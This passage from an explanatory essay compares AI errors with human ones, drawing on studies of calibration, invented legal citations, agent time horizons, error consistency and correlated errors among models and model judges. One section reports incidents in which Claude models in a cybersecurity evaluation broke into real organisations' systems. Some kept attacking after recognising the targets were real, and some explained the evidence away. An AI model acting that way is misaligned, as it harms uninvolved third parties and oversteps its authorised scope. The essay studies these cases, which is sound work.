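Schneier and Sanders claimed that language models are as confident when wrong as when right, but the evidence from GPT-4 is more mixed. In results from 2023, after the first stage of training, the probabilities GPT-4 assigned to its answers on multiple-choice questions closely matched how often those answers were correct. The match was weaker after reinforcement learning, the later stage that turned the model into an assistant by rewarding preferred answers. Most users never see these probabilities, and the results don't show how well the wording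 of an answer conveys doubt.

Some evidence suggests that newer models admit ignorance more often. In the post announcing the paper by Kalai and colleagues, OpenAI compared two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be hard.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

A ranking by accuracy would put o4-mini slightly ahead, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. The other model is much more useful to a person checking the answers, because it declined to answer about half of the questions and the person knows to look those up elsewhere. When it did answer, it was still wrong more often than right, so its answers to questions of this kind could not be relied on.

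A reader can also get a warning of a mistake by asking the same question again. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for one person's birthday, which showed that it was guessing. A single answer would not have shown this. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies that detect made-up answers by looking for inconsistent responses to related questions. Schneier and Sanders recommend a similar method, repeated questioning. The method can't detect an error that a model repeats every time.

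### Invented court cases

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger sued an airline in New York over a knee injury from a serving cart. In 2023 his lawyers filed a brief citing several court decisions that did not exist. Steven Schwartz, who did the research, had got them from ChatGPT, and he told the court he hadn't realised it could make up cases. He had asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real, and it answered that it was. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief without looking up the cases. Avianca's lawyers reported that they couldn't find them, and the judge, P. Kevin Castel, fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

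Lawyers make mistakes with citations, such as getting a page number wrong, misquoting a judgment, overstating what it decided or overlooking a later decision that overruled it. Each of these errors involves a real case, and a reader who looks it up will usually find it and see the mistake. A lawyer who made up a decision, complete with judges and quotations, would be committing fraud. Nobody expects a competent and honest colleague to do this by accident, so when a language model does it, the error is alien by the definition used here.

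Professional review was poorly suited to catching invented cases. A partner who reviews a brief mainly considers whether the argument is sound and the cases support it. Checking citations traditionally meant confirming the details and making sure that the case was still good law. Hardly anyone needed to ask whether a case existed, because lawyers found their cases in law reports and databases that contained only real ones. ChatGPT, however, could invent cases and cite them in the usual format. One of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, had a plausible airline as defendant, a named court, and a volume and page number that belonged to an unrelated case.

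The format that made the citations convincing also made them easy to check. Avianca's lawyers needed no special expertise to discover that the cases weren't in any database. When the court demanded copies of the decisions, Schwartz's firm submitted text that ChatGPT had produced. Judge Castel read the supposed decision in *Varghese* and called its legal analysis "gibberish", but a colleague who saw only the case's name in a brief had no sign of the error.

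The theory of Kalai and colleagues fits this kind of invention well. Famous decisions appear in thousands of documents, but the name, date and page number of an ordinary one may appear in very few, and a model can't work out the rest from the parties' names. When asked for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, three chatbots that weren't searching the web also invented plausible titles, each different and all wrong. Models that search a legal database should be better at telling whether a case exists, but they can still misdescribe what it decided.

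Invented citations have kept appearing since the Avianca case, even though its wide publicity gave lawyers every reason to foresee them. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, maintains a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. By November 2025 it contained more than 500 decisions from many countries.

That number isn't an error rate. It depends on how many people use AI for legal work, which has grown greatly since 2023, and it omits every invention that no court noticed. Many of the entries involve people who represented themselves and had no colleague to review their work. But others involve practising lawyers, who must have known of the general danger and still didn't look up the particular case they were citing. Automation bias may be part of the reason, as with the radiologists who followed wrong suggestions.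 Lawyers under time pressure may also feel that checking every citation would use up the time the tool had saved.

Looking up each case by name takes a few minutes and would catch nearly all the invented ones. It would not catch a real decision that a model cites for something the judges never said. Finding that error requires reading the decision, which lawyers sometimes failed to do long before they had language models.

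## Agents working on long tasks

An AI agent is a language model that runs commands, reads the results and decides what to do next. It may take many steps before anyone looks at its work, and an early mistake can spoil everything after it, as it can for a person. Researchers have studied whether agents fail on the tasks that people find hard, and whether an agent fails in the same way when it tries a task again.

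### Human time as a guide to difficulty

A simple way to compare agents with people is to time people on a task and see whether that time predicts how often agents complete it. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, a research non-profit, did this with 170 tasks in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The tasks were mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person seconds, such as picking out which of four files contains a list of commands. Finding a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and the longest tasks take many hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks to establish these times, and the researchers had each AI model attempt each task about eight times.

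At a coarse level, agents and people have trouble with the same work. Both failed more often on tasks that took people longer. On a logarithmic scale, human time accounted for about four-fifths of the variation in the models' average success rate (R² is 0.83 in a figure caption and about 0.80 in the main text). People succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at tasks of up to 30 seconds (95%), but in only 286 of 558 attempts at longer tasks (51%).

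The relation between how long a task takes people and how often models succeed at it is strong partly because the tasks range from one second to 30 hours. Over so wide a range, almost any sensible measure of difficulty would predict success fairly well. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on a later set of 228 tasks. They estimated how hard each task was for the models and compared this with how long it took people. Difficulty for the models rose with human time over most of the range, but was nearly constant between 2 and 30 minutes. Knowing that one task takes a person 5 minutes and another takes 25 therefore gives little help in predicting which one a model is more likely to fail.

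The relation between task length and success also looks weaker outside software. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), which used thousands of workers' evaluations of AI on labour-market tasks, found that success fell more gradually with task length than it does in software. Errors in the recorded durations are unlikely to explain the difference. Nguyen and Fithian add that METR found only a low correlation when the tasks involved understanding videos.

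Human time is a rough measure. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that 80% of individual human attempts take between a third and three times a task's true length. The set of 228 tasks introduced in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) includes 31 that take eight hours or more, but only five of those have measured human times, and the other 26 have estimates. Random errors in the times would make the measured relation between human time and AI success weaker than the true one, so human time may predict success somewhat better than these studies suggest.

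It also matters which people set the times. On a small set of METR's own programming jobs, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix a problem as the people who maintained the code. The models did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times predicted, so they seem to struggle with the same things as a capable newcomer. Kwa and colleagues also rated tasks for "messiness" on 16 features, such as whether the environment changes while the agent works, and found that models did worse on messier tasks even when the tasks were equally long. In the failed attempts the researchers read, agents appeared to struggle most when they got no clear feedback or had to seek out information they hadn't been given. New employees have trouble with this too, but the study has no comparable figures for people.

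### Failures on short tasks

METR sums up each model's results as a time horizon. The 50% horizon is the length of task, in human time, that the model should complete half the time. To find it, the researchers fit a curve to the model's results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time a person needs to do the task, *h* is the 50% horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The same curve gives an 80% horizon, which was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon for the models in the 2025 study.

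Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, had a much larger gap. Its 50% horizon on METR's older set of tasks was nearly 11 times its 80% horizon (4 hours and 49 minutes versus 27 minutes), according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

If an agent had the same chance of failing in every minute of work, its success rate would have a half-life, like a radioactive substance. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) raises this possibility. The table compares that assumption with METR's curve for Opus 4.5, using the value of β (about 0.58) that fits both reported horizons.

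| Time a person needs | Success on METR's curve | Success with a constant risk per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 96% | over 99% |
| 5 minutes | 91% | 99% |
| 27 minutes | 80% | 94% |
| 2 hours | 63% | 75% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% | 32% |

On METR's curve, Opus 4.5 fails about one five-minute task in twelve but completes more than two in five eight-hour tasks.

The curve probably exaggerates how often the model fails short tasks. METR explained in a March 2026 note that models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and a few such failures flatten the whole curve. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a success for the newer Claude Opus 4.6, the model's 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, while its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. METR had also just corrected a fitting mistake that made all earlier curves slightly too shallow. The 27-minute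 figure is therefore probably too low, although the failures on easy tasks that pulled it down did happen. The estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes has a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, according to METR's announcement, quoted in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*.

People also fail easy tasks. METR mentions research suggesting that people get trivial tasks wrong once in every 100 or 200 attempts, and METR's own testers, working against the clock, failed 5% of the tasks that take seconds. So an occasional failure on a trivial task doesn't by itself make an agent's mistakes alien. That depends on which trivial tasks it fails, which an overall success rate can't show.

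These tests no longer measure the newest models well. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), even the larger set of tasks was nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could already do most of it. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its current results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. When a model fails so few tasks, there are few failures to compare with how long the tasks take people. The evidence that agents fail where people struggle therefore comes mainly from models weaker than today's.

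Kwa and colleagues also sorted a sample of failed attempts by what went wrong, which gives some evidence about the form of agents' errors.

| What went wrong | GPT-4 (November 2023) | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated actions that had already failed | 12 | 2 |
| Gave up too early | 8 | 16 |
| Reasoned or calculated wrongly | 6 | 7 |
| Planned badly or chose the wrong tool | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 31 | 32 |

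Someone who has managed people would recognize everything in this list. The main change is that o1 rarely got stuck repeating a failed action, which accounted for more than a third of GPT-4's failures. o1 gave up early in more cases, but it also completed more tasks and its remaining failures were on harder ones, so the higher count doesn't mean that it gave up more readily. The categories are also broad enough that "reasoned wrongly" could cover both an error any programmer might make and one that no programmer would.

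### Failing the same way twice

A colleague who doesn't know how to do something will usually fail at it again tomorrow, but one who was just careless will probably succeed. Similarly, running an agent on the same task twice is a useful check only if its mistakes are like the careless colleague's.

METR's results suggest that agents mostly repeat their successes and failures when they retry a task. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of cases, a model's attempts at a task either all succeeded or all failed. The figure would have been about 60% if attempts were independent and their chance of success depended only on the model and the length of the task. For example, METR reports that among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the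 mixed third, a second attempt after a failure will succeed only one time in six.

But two attempts can fail in different ways. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), a study from a research programme run by Anthropic, examined the answers themselves. The study tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, which come in several sizes. The tasks included answering multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairing faulty software, and answering questions about how the model would behave in situations relevant to safety. Each model attempted each question at least 30 times. For the science and general-knowledge questions, it made three attempts with each of ten sets of sample questions placed before the real one.

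The study divides a model's error into two parts. Bias is the error in its average answer, and variance measures how much the individual answers scatter around that average:

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

Error-incoherence is 0 if the model always gives the same wrong answer, and it approaches 1 if the errors almost cancel out on average. The study uses several versions of this calculation, which gave similar results. The one based on squared differences is the easiest to follow. Suppose A is the right answer, and a model answers A four times in ten, B three times and C three times. Its average answer is 0.4 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.3 for C, while the right answer is 1 for A and 0 for the others. Therefore:

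bias² = 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.54

variance = (0.4 × 0.6) + (0.3 × 0.7) + (0.3 × 0.7) = 0.66

error-incoherence = 0.66 / (0.54 + 0.66) = 0.55

The table adds two other models for comparison.

| Answers in ten attempts | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B every time | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 0 |
| A four times, B three times, C three times | 0.54 | 0.66 | 1.20 | 0.55 |
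| A nine times, B once | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.90 |

If every question has only one tempting wrong answer, a test's error-incoherence equals the chance that a second attempt at a question succeeds when the first failed.

Error-incoherence rose with the amount of reasoning or the number of actions in every setting that Hägele and colleagues tried. Harder questions need more reasoning, so the researchers also split each model's attempts at each question into those with more reasoning than usual and those with less. Both halves were about equally accurate, but the errors in the longer half were less consistent. Telling a model in advance to reason for longer did not have this effect, and slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4.

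The effect of model size on consistency depended on question difficulty. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were equally or less consistent, though the researchers describe that trend as noisy. The larger models were more accurate at every difficulty level. On the hardest questions, bias fell faster than variance as model size increased, so inconsistency accounted for more of the remaining error.

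When Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers to science questions in groups of up to 32, the variance was inversely proportional to the group size, but the bias stayed the same. Combining attempts is harder with an agent, because someone would have to undo its actions before each new attempt.

### Disagreement about the "hot mess"

Hägele and colleagues conclude that if advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, the failures will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Several critics on the forum LessWrong thought this conclusion went well beyond the evidence.

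RobertM points out in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that error-incoherence is a proportion, so it doesn't measure how large the error is. A model with tiny variance and even smaller bias counts as highly incoherent, while a broken program that gives the same answer to everything counts as perfectly coherent. The table above shows the same problem, because the model that is right nine times in ten has the highest incoherence score. He also argues that making consistent errors because of a lack of ability is different from making them because of a lack of inclination. A model that always gets a chemistry question wrong presumably isn't trying to get it wrong, so its exam results are weak evidence about what goals it would pursue.

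In replies to RobertM, members of the research team agreed that "coherence" had been a confusing term and that some of their writing, especially a blog post, overstated the study's implications for AI safety. They revised the post. They still maintained that errors are less consistent on longer tasks, a finding they called extremely robust, and they stood by the narrower claim that greater intelligence does not reliably make errors more consistent.

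*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* accepts the correlation but proposes a different cause. A short chain of plausible reasoning may lead to only one or two of the available answers, while a long one could justify almost any of them. If so, the result reflects the questions and might hold for anyone who answered them. Comparing longer and shorter attempts at the same question doesn't rule this out. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* objects that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

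These criticisms matter more for predictions about future AI than for present use. Whatever the cause, asking again is more likely to expose a wrong answer when it followed unusually long reasoning. But the study did not give its tests to people, so it can't show whether people's errors also become less consistent on long problems. Its only comparison with people is a survey in which one group ranked AI models, animals, well-known people and organisations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by how coherently they behave. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. These rankings reflect reputation, which is quite different from how consistently someone answers the same exam question.

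### Real organisations taken for simulated ones

Most of these studies score the end result of a task. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how a single false belief persisted through long stretches of an agent's work. Anthropic was testing whether its Claude models could break into another machine and find a hidden piece of information. The models were told that everything was simulated and that they had no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the exercises. In six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic later reviewed, models mistook the systems of three real organisations for part of the exercise and broke into them.

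The three models responded differently to signs that the targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. In all four of its runs, it eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real, but it did not stop. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

Claude Mythos 5 noted early on that its plan would be a real attack if the internet were real, and that this would be "NOT okay". It then dismissed the concern because it didn't recognise the genuine organisations that vouched for the security of its connections, and because it took the 2026 date on the systems as proof that they were staged. It never reconsidered. When outside computers later reacted to its actions, it took them for scripted characters in the exercise. An unreleased research model also first assumed that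 its targets were simulated, but it stopped once it concluded that one of them was real.

People also persist with a plan after the evidence stops supporting it. Pilots sometimes fly on into worsening weather when they should turn back. In James Reason's terms, this is a mistake rather than a slip. People with a settled view of a situation can often make new facts fit it. The models also had good reason for their initial view, because the people in charge had told them it was true and such exercises commonly include realistic details. Staff at Anthropic and Irregular also wrongly believed that there was no internet access, from at least April, when the earliest incidents happened, until late July.

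Some of what followed is harder to imagine a person doing. A model might take the current year as evidence that the world around it is fake, probably because most of its training text comes from earlier years, but no competent person would. Anthropic thinks a human participant who had to go to as much trouble as Mythos 5 did would likely have realised that this was no longer just an exercise. That is plausible, though it is a judgement rather than a test result. A person who had written that an action would be wrong if the target were real would probably also have asked the organisers before going ahead.

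The four runs of Opus 4.7 ended the same way, which looks more like one repeated error than several scattered ones. But Anthropic was searching for runs that had gone wrong, so these four can't show how consistently the model behaves. The rate of six in 141,006 runs also doesn't show how often models explain away contrary evidence, because most runs may never have reached a real system. Only the newest of the three models stopped, but Anthropic warns against concluding much from that.

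This is also Anthropic's account of its own failure, and Anthropic describes the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. Irregular said its own investigation was ongoing, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), and Anthropic was discussing an independent review with METR.

The models' reasoning was available in plain English, and anyone who read the argument about the date would have seen it was wrong. But Anthropic didn't look for such cases until July, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed anything. Anthropic says that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

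## Several models making the same mistake

People can't read every log that agents like Mythos 5 produce. A company can have a second language model check the first, but this helps only if the two make different mistakes. If one accountant misreads a new tax rule, a colleague may well read it correctly, but when a language model misreads the rule, every copy of it may do the same, and so may models from other companies. A mistake that looks human in any one answer can therefore recur more often than it would among people.

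### Agreement on wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards: Stanford's Helm (71 models, 14,042 questions) and one run by HuggingFace (349 models, 12,032 questions). Two models that picked wrong options at random would agree 33% of the time on Helm and 13% on HuggingFace, where most questions have more options. The real models agreed 60% and 42% of the time.

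Models from the same company agreed more often, but only by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on HuggingFace. On Helm, accuracy mattered more than company. In the researchers' regression, two models of average accuracy from different companies gave the same wrong answer on about 60% of the questions both got wrong, and two that were each one standard deviation more accurate did so on about 74%. For one Google model and one from the company Writer, the figure was 99.9%, though neither company has announced a connection between the models. Customers who buy from two companies may get less variety than they expect.

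But random choice is a low standard for comparison, because people who write multiple-choice tests try to make some wrong options tempting. Suppose one wrong option attracts 70% of the people who get a question wrong, and two others attract 15% each. Two people who answer independently and both get it wrong will choose the same wrong option about 54% of the time. Kim and colleagues did not give the questions to people, so their 60% figure doesn't show that models agree more than people do.

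In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues extended κ so that two different wrong answers count as a disagreement. They compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers and found that the more accurate models made more similar mistakes.

### Models that grade other models

Shared mistakes can inflate scores when one model grades another. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key, models less accurate than that one scored too high, because their wrong answers counted as right whenever it had made the same mistake. More accurate models scored too low, because their correct answers counted as wrong on questions it had missed.

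Goel and colleagues tested nine models as judges of 39 others on 8,707 questions. The judges saw written answers without an answer key. A large Qwen model marked 71% of a much smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% versus 41%). All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). These are correlations, and nobody has yet made a model less similar to its judge without also changing its abilities. But the pattern is what we would expect if judges miss errors they would make themselves.

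People do something similar. Goel and colleagues cite research showing that recruiters favour candidates with skills like their own.

### Forecasting

Averaging several forecasters' predictions often improves accuracy because their errors partly cancel. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested whether this works with models from three companies. He gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus. An error was the forecast minus the outcome, with "yes" counted as 1 and "no" as 0. The correlation between two models' errors was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini.

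Some of the answers may have been in the models' training data, since the questions resolved between 2019 and 2025. Spiro flagged the 27% of questions on which all three models were right and extremely confident. Without those questions, the average correlation was 0.78, against 0.77 for the full set, so leaks of that kind don't explain the correlation. The filter would have missed questions whose answers only one or two of the models knew.

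A bigger problem is that the two errors in each comparison contain the same outcome. Suppose two people ignore the questions and each name a random probability between 0 and 1, and half of the questions resolve "yes". The outcomes have a variance of 1/4 and the random forecasts a variance of 1/12, so the correlation between the two people's errors is:

(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75

Two people's errors can correlate just because neither could foresee the outcome, so a correlation of 0.74 to 0.82 is weak evidence that the models share mistakes. Spiro compares it with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but takes that range from earlier research, not from people who answered the same 568 questions.

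All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, so averaging their forecasts would not remove the bias. Like human forecasters on Metaculus before ChatGPT's release, the models overestimated most on technology questions and much less on economic ones. The correlation between the models' bias and the human bias across subject areas was 0.87, but with only five areas it could easily be a coincidence.

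### How many forecasters ten copies are worth

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had ten copies of a small Llama model bet in a simulated market on which of two answers to a question was true. They estimate that the ten copies were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters.

To see where such a number comes from, suppose that *N* forecasters have errors with the same variance σ², and that the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. The error of their average forecast then has this variance:

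σ² × [1 + (*N* − 1)ρ] / *N*

The average of *M* independent forecasters has an error variance of σ²/*M*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of forecasters:

*M* = *N* / [1 + (*N* − 1)ρ]

When Begin and colleagues had copies of four small models answer separately, without seeing a market price, two copies of the same model had an average error correlation of 0.68. For ten copies:

*M* = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68) = 10 / 7.12 ≈ 1.4

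Adding copies barely helps, because the effective number of independent copies cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is about 1.5 here. Markets with 5, 10, 20 or 40 copies were right 66 to 70% of the time, no better than one copy working alone (70%). Copies of different models had a correlation of 0.40, so ten of them are equivalent to about 2.2 independent copies.

Long before language models, Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. This effective number describes how much averaging reduces scattered errors. It doesn't measure accuracy, so one excellent forecaster can be better than ten independent poor ones.

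The market study used small models, and its questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. Models that learned the same misconception from the web will get the same questions wrong more often on this test than on most. The questions also concerned known facts, so the figure of 1.4 may not hold for forecasts of real events.

### The choice of baseline

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) argues that we can't say models agree "too much" without first saying how much agreement to expect. It also argues that comparing models with random choice, as Garg and colleagues did in the leaderboard study, ignores how hard each question is.

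Suppose two models each answer 95% of easy questions and 45% of hard questions correctly, and a test has equal numbers of both. Within each group, their errors are unrelated. Each model is right 70% of the time overall, so the usual calculation of κ puts chance agreement at 58%. The models will agree on 70.5% of the questions, which gives a κ of 0.30, even though their errors are related only because both models get more of the hard questions wrong.

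Jo and colleagues therefore used a model from educational testing, in which the chance of a right answer depends on both the solver and the question:

chance of a right answer = Φ(*aθ* + *d*)

Here *θ* is the solver's ability, *d* is how easy the question is, *a* is how much ability matters for that question, and Φ turns the result into a probability. They fitted the formula to each answer option separately, so it also allowed for wrong options that all solvers tend to pick. On the Helm data, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models now agreed slightly less than expected.

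This doesn't show that the models were independent, because the researchers had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model shares a weakness, the questions that expose it look hard. Jo and colleagues found almost no excess agreement when they analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably share much of their training, but it appeared when they added other companies' models. They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any agreement. They conclude that the Helm data can't settle the matter, but that the HuggingFace data contain some excess agreement, because models there fell into groups that matched their developers and families rather than their strengths in particular subjects.

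In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs. Each model agreed with the reference answer 91 to 93% of the time, and their errors tended to fall on the same pairs, with an average correlation of 0.56. The researchers also tested three Gemini models. After they adjusted for the difficulty of each pair, measured by how well smaller models did on it, the average correlation among all six models' errors was still 0.47.

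The questions that are hard for a small model may not be the ones that are hard for a much better model, so the adjustment could be too weak. The reference answers may also contain errors. If 3% of them were wrong and all three models answered those questions correctly, the correlation would be about 0.36 even if the models' real mistakes were unrelated. The evidence that leading models share errors is fairly good, but the exact extent is uncertain.

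### Comparison with human professions

Members of a profession share mistakes too. A medical school that teaches an outdated dose will produce many doctors who prescribe it, and fashions in treatment spread among doctors who trained in different places. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, derive the correlation between two judges from five quantities that describe the judges and the environment they are judging. Two experts may agree because they think alike or because the same evidence misleads them.

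Language models learn from much of the same web text, and they may also pick up common habits later, when developers train them to give answers that people prefer. Begin and colleagues found that this training raised the error correlation between copies of one open model from 0.56 to 0.80. Hossain and colleagues tried a different form of preference training on three small models, and the correlation fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. Their training hardly changed the models' accuracy, so it may have been too light to show an effect.

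*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) makes the most direct comparison with people so far. The study used sentence pairs that many people had labelled according to whether one sentence follows from the other, a question on which they often disagree. A panel of 32 models predicted how people's labels would divide only about as well as two to four randomly chosen people did (2.3 to 3.8, depending on the dataset). The target was human opinion itself, so randomly chosen people were an unbiased sample of it and the models were not. The result therefore shows that a large panel of models is a poor substitute for a survey, but not that models share more factual errors than experts do.

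To show that models make the same mistakes as each other more often than people do, researchers would need to ask models and working professionals the same questions, with each person answering alone and without AI. They would also have to record which wrong answer each gave and compare groups of similar accuracy. Studies of image recognition have come closest to this, and on some distorted pictures two networks shared many more errors than two people did. No study described here makes this comparison between doctors, lawyers or accountants and the language models they might use.

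Such a study should also account for how many people use each model. Suppose three models have 60%, 25% and 15% of the users. Two randomly chosen users will have the same model about 45% of the time. If errors have a correlation of 0.68 between copies of one model and 0.40 between different models, the average correlation between two users' models is about 0.52. Two randomly chosen doctors are never copies of each other, so a profession would need very uniform training to reach the same average.

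### Second opinions

Getting a second opinion from another model won't reveal an error that both models make, whether they make it because the question is hard for every model or because they learned the same falsehood.

Suppose two models are each wrong 8% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, the second will be right on 92% of the questions the first gets wrong. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, it will be right on only about 40% of them. (The correlation equals κ when the models are equally accurate, so this follows from the formula for two readers of a mammogram.) Asking a model from another company may not help much, because in Hossain and colleagues' tests the errors of the leading models from different companies were about as correlated as those of the three Gemini models.

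Larger panels have the same weakness. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine models on a panel were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, we would expect fewer than one such case. Anyone who saw a unanimous vote on one of those items would have had no warning that it was wrong. The table gives the effective number of votes for several panels.

| Panel | Average error correlation | Effective number |
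|---|---|---|
| Ten copies of one small model (Begin and colleagues) | 0.68 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Nine models (*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five small open models, each with two prompts (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |

The correlations come from different tasks, so they aren't a reliable way to rank the panels. A more varied panel can also be less accurate. When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to six leading ones, the effective number rose from 1.9 to 3.8, but the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone.

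*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) points out that models can agree almost everywhere and still be useful together, provided that they differ where one of them is wrong. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) reports that equally good medical models sometimes give different predictions for the same patient. This is worrying if a hospital uses only one of them, but a hospital that runs several can ask a doctor to review the cases where they disagree.

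### The size of a single accident

Shared errors also change how harm is distributed, even when the average error rate stays the same. Suppose 1,000 accounting firms must apply a new tax rule, and each has a 1% chance of misreading it. If the firms read it independently, about 10 will get it wrong, and almost never more than 25. If they all rely on the same model, which misreads the rule either for everyone or for no one, the average is still 10, but there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 get it wrong.

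Copies of a model don't always give the same answer, so the real pattern would lie between these extremes. If the correlation is 0.68 and one firm has made the mistake, each of the others has about a 68% chance of having made it too. About 680 other firms would then be affected, compared with 10 if the errors were unrelated. These figures assume that the correlation measured on TruthfulQA also applies to rare errors, which nobody has tested.

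Kim and colleagues simulated a similar effect in hiring. Twenty firms with the same job description each invited the top quarter of applicants to an interview. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would have received no invitation. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. The 20% isn't an error rate, because many of those applicants may have been unsuitable, and twenty firms that all ranked perfectly would reject the same 75%. But an applicant whom one model wrongly rejects is less likely to find a firm that judges differently.

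A widespread mistake can be easier to notice than a rare one, and a developer can correct it in every copy of the model at once, as companies do with the shared software in driverless cars. How soon that happens depends on who is checking. If the tax authority reviewed returns with the same model that the accountants had used, it would probably accept most of the incorrect returns.

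## Whether human precedents understate the risk

The table compares the eight cases on the four tests. "Not measured" means that none of the studies described so far tested it.

| Case | Location | Form | Foresight | Recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted images | Partly shared | Often shared on moderately hard pictures | Not measured | Not measured |
| Altered images | People read them correctly | Slight pull towards the machine's answer | Above chance, given a short list | Obvious to anyone who looks |
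| Go | Novices handle these positions | Not measured | Nobody exploited it for three years | Plain to experienced players |
| Driverless cars | Different mix of crashes | Two of three failures unlike a driver's | Poor until failures repeated | Immediate in one crash, but too late |
| Medical scans | Misses overlap well beyond chance | Not measured | Not measured | Readers caught fewer misses with the software on |
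| Reasoning problems | Close on some tests, weak on others | Often the same fallacies and wrong rules | Not measured | Not measured |
| Chatbot answers | More errors on harder questions | Invented cases and dates | Poor after seeing one answer | Wrong answers often accepted |
| Agents | More failures on longer tasks | Familiar in one small sample | Not measured | Missed for months in one incident |

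The evidence is better for the rows on images and reasoning, which are based on experiments, than for the rows on cars and agents, which are based partly on a few incidents that investigators examined closely.

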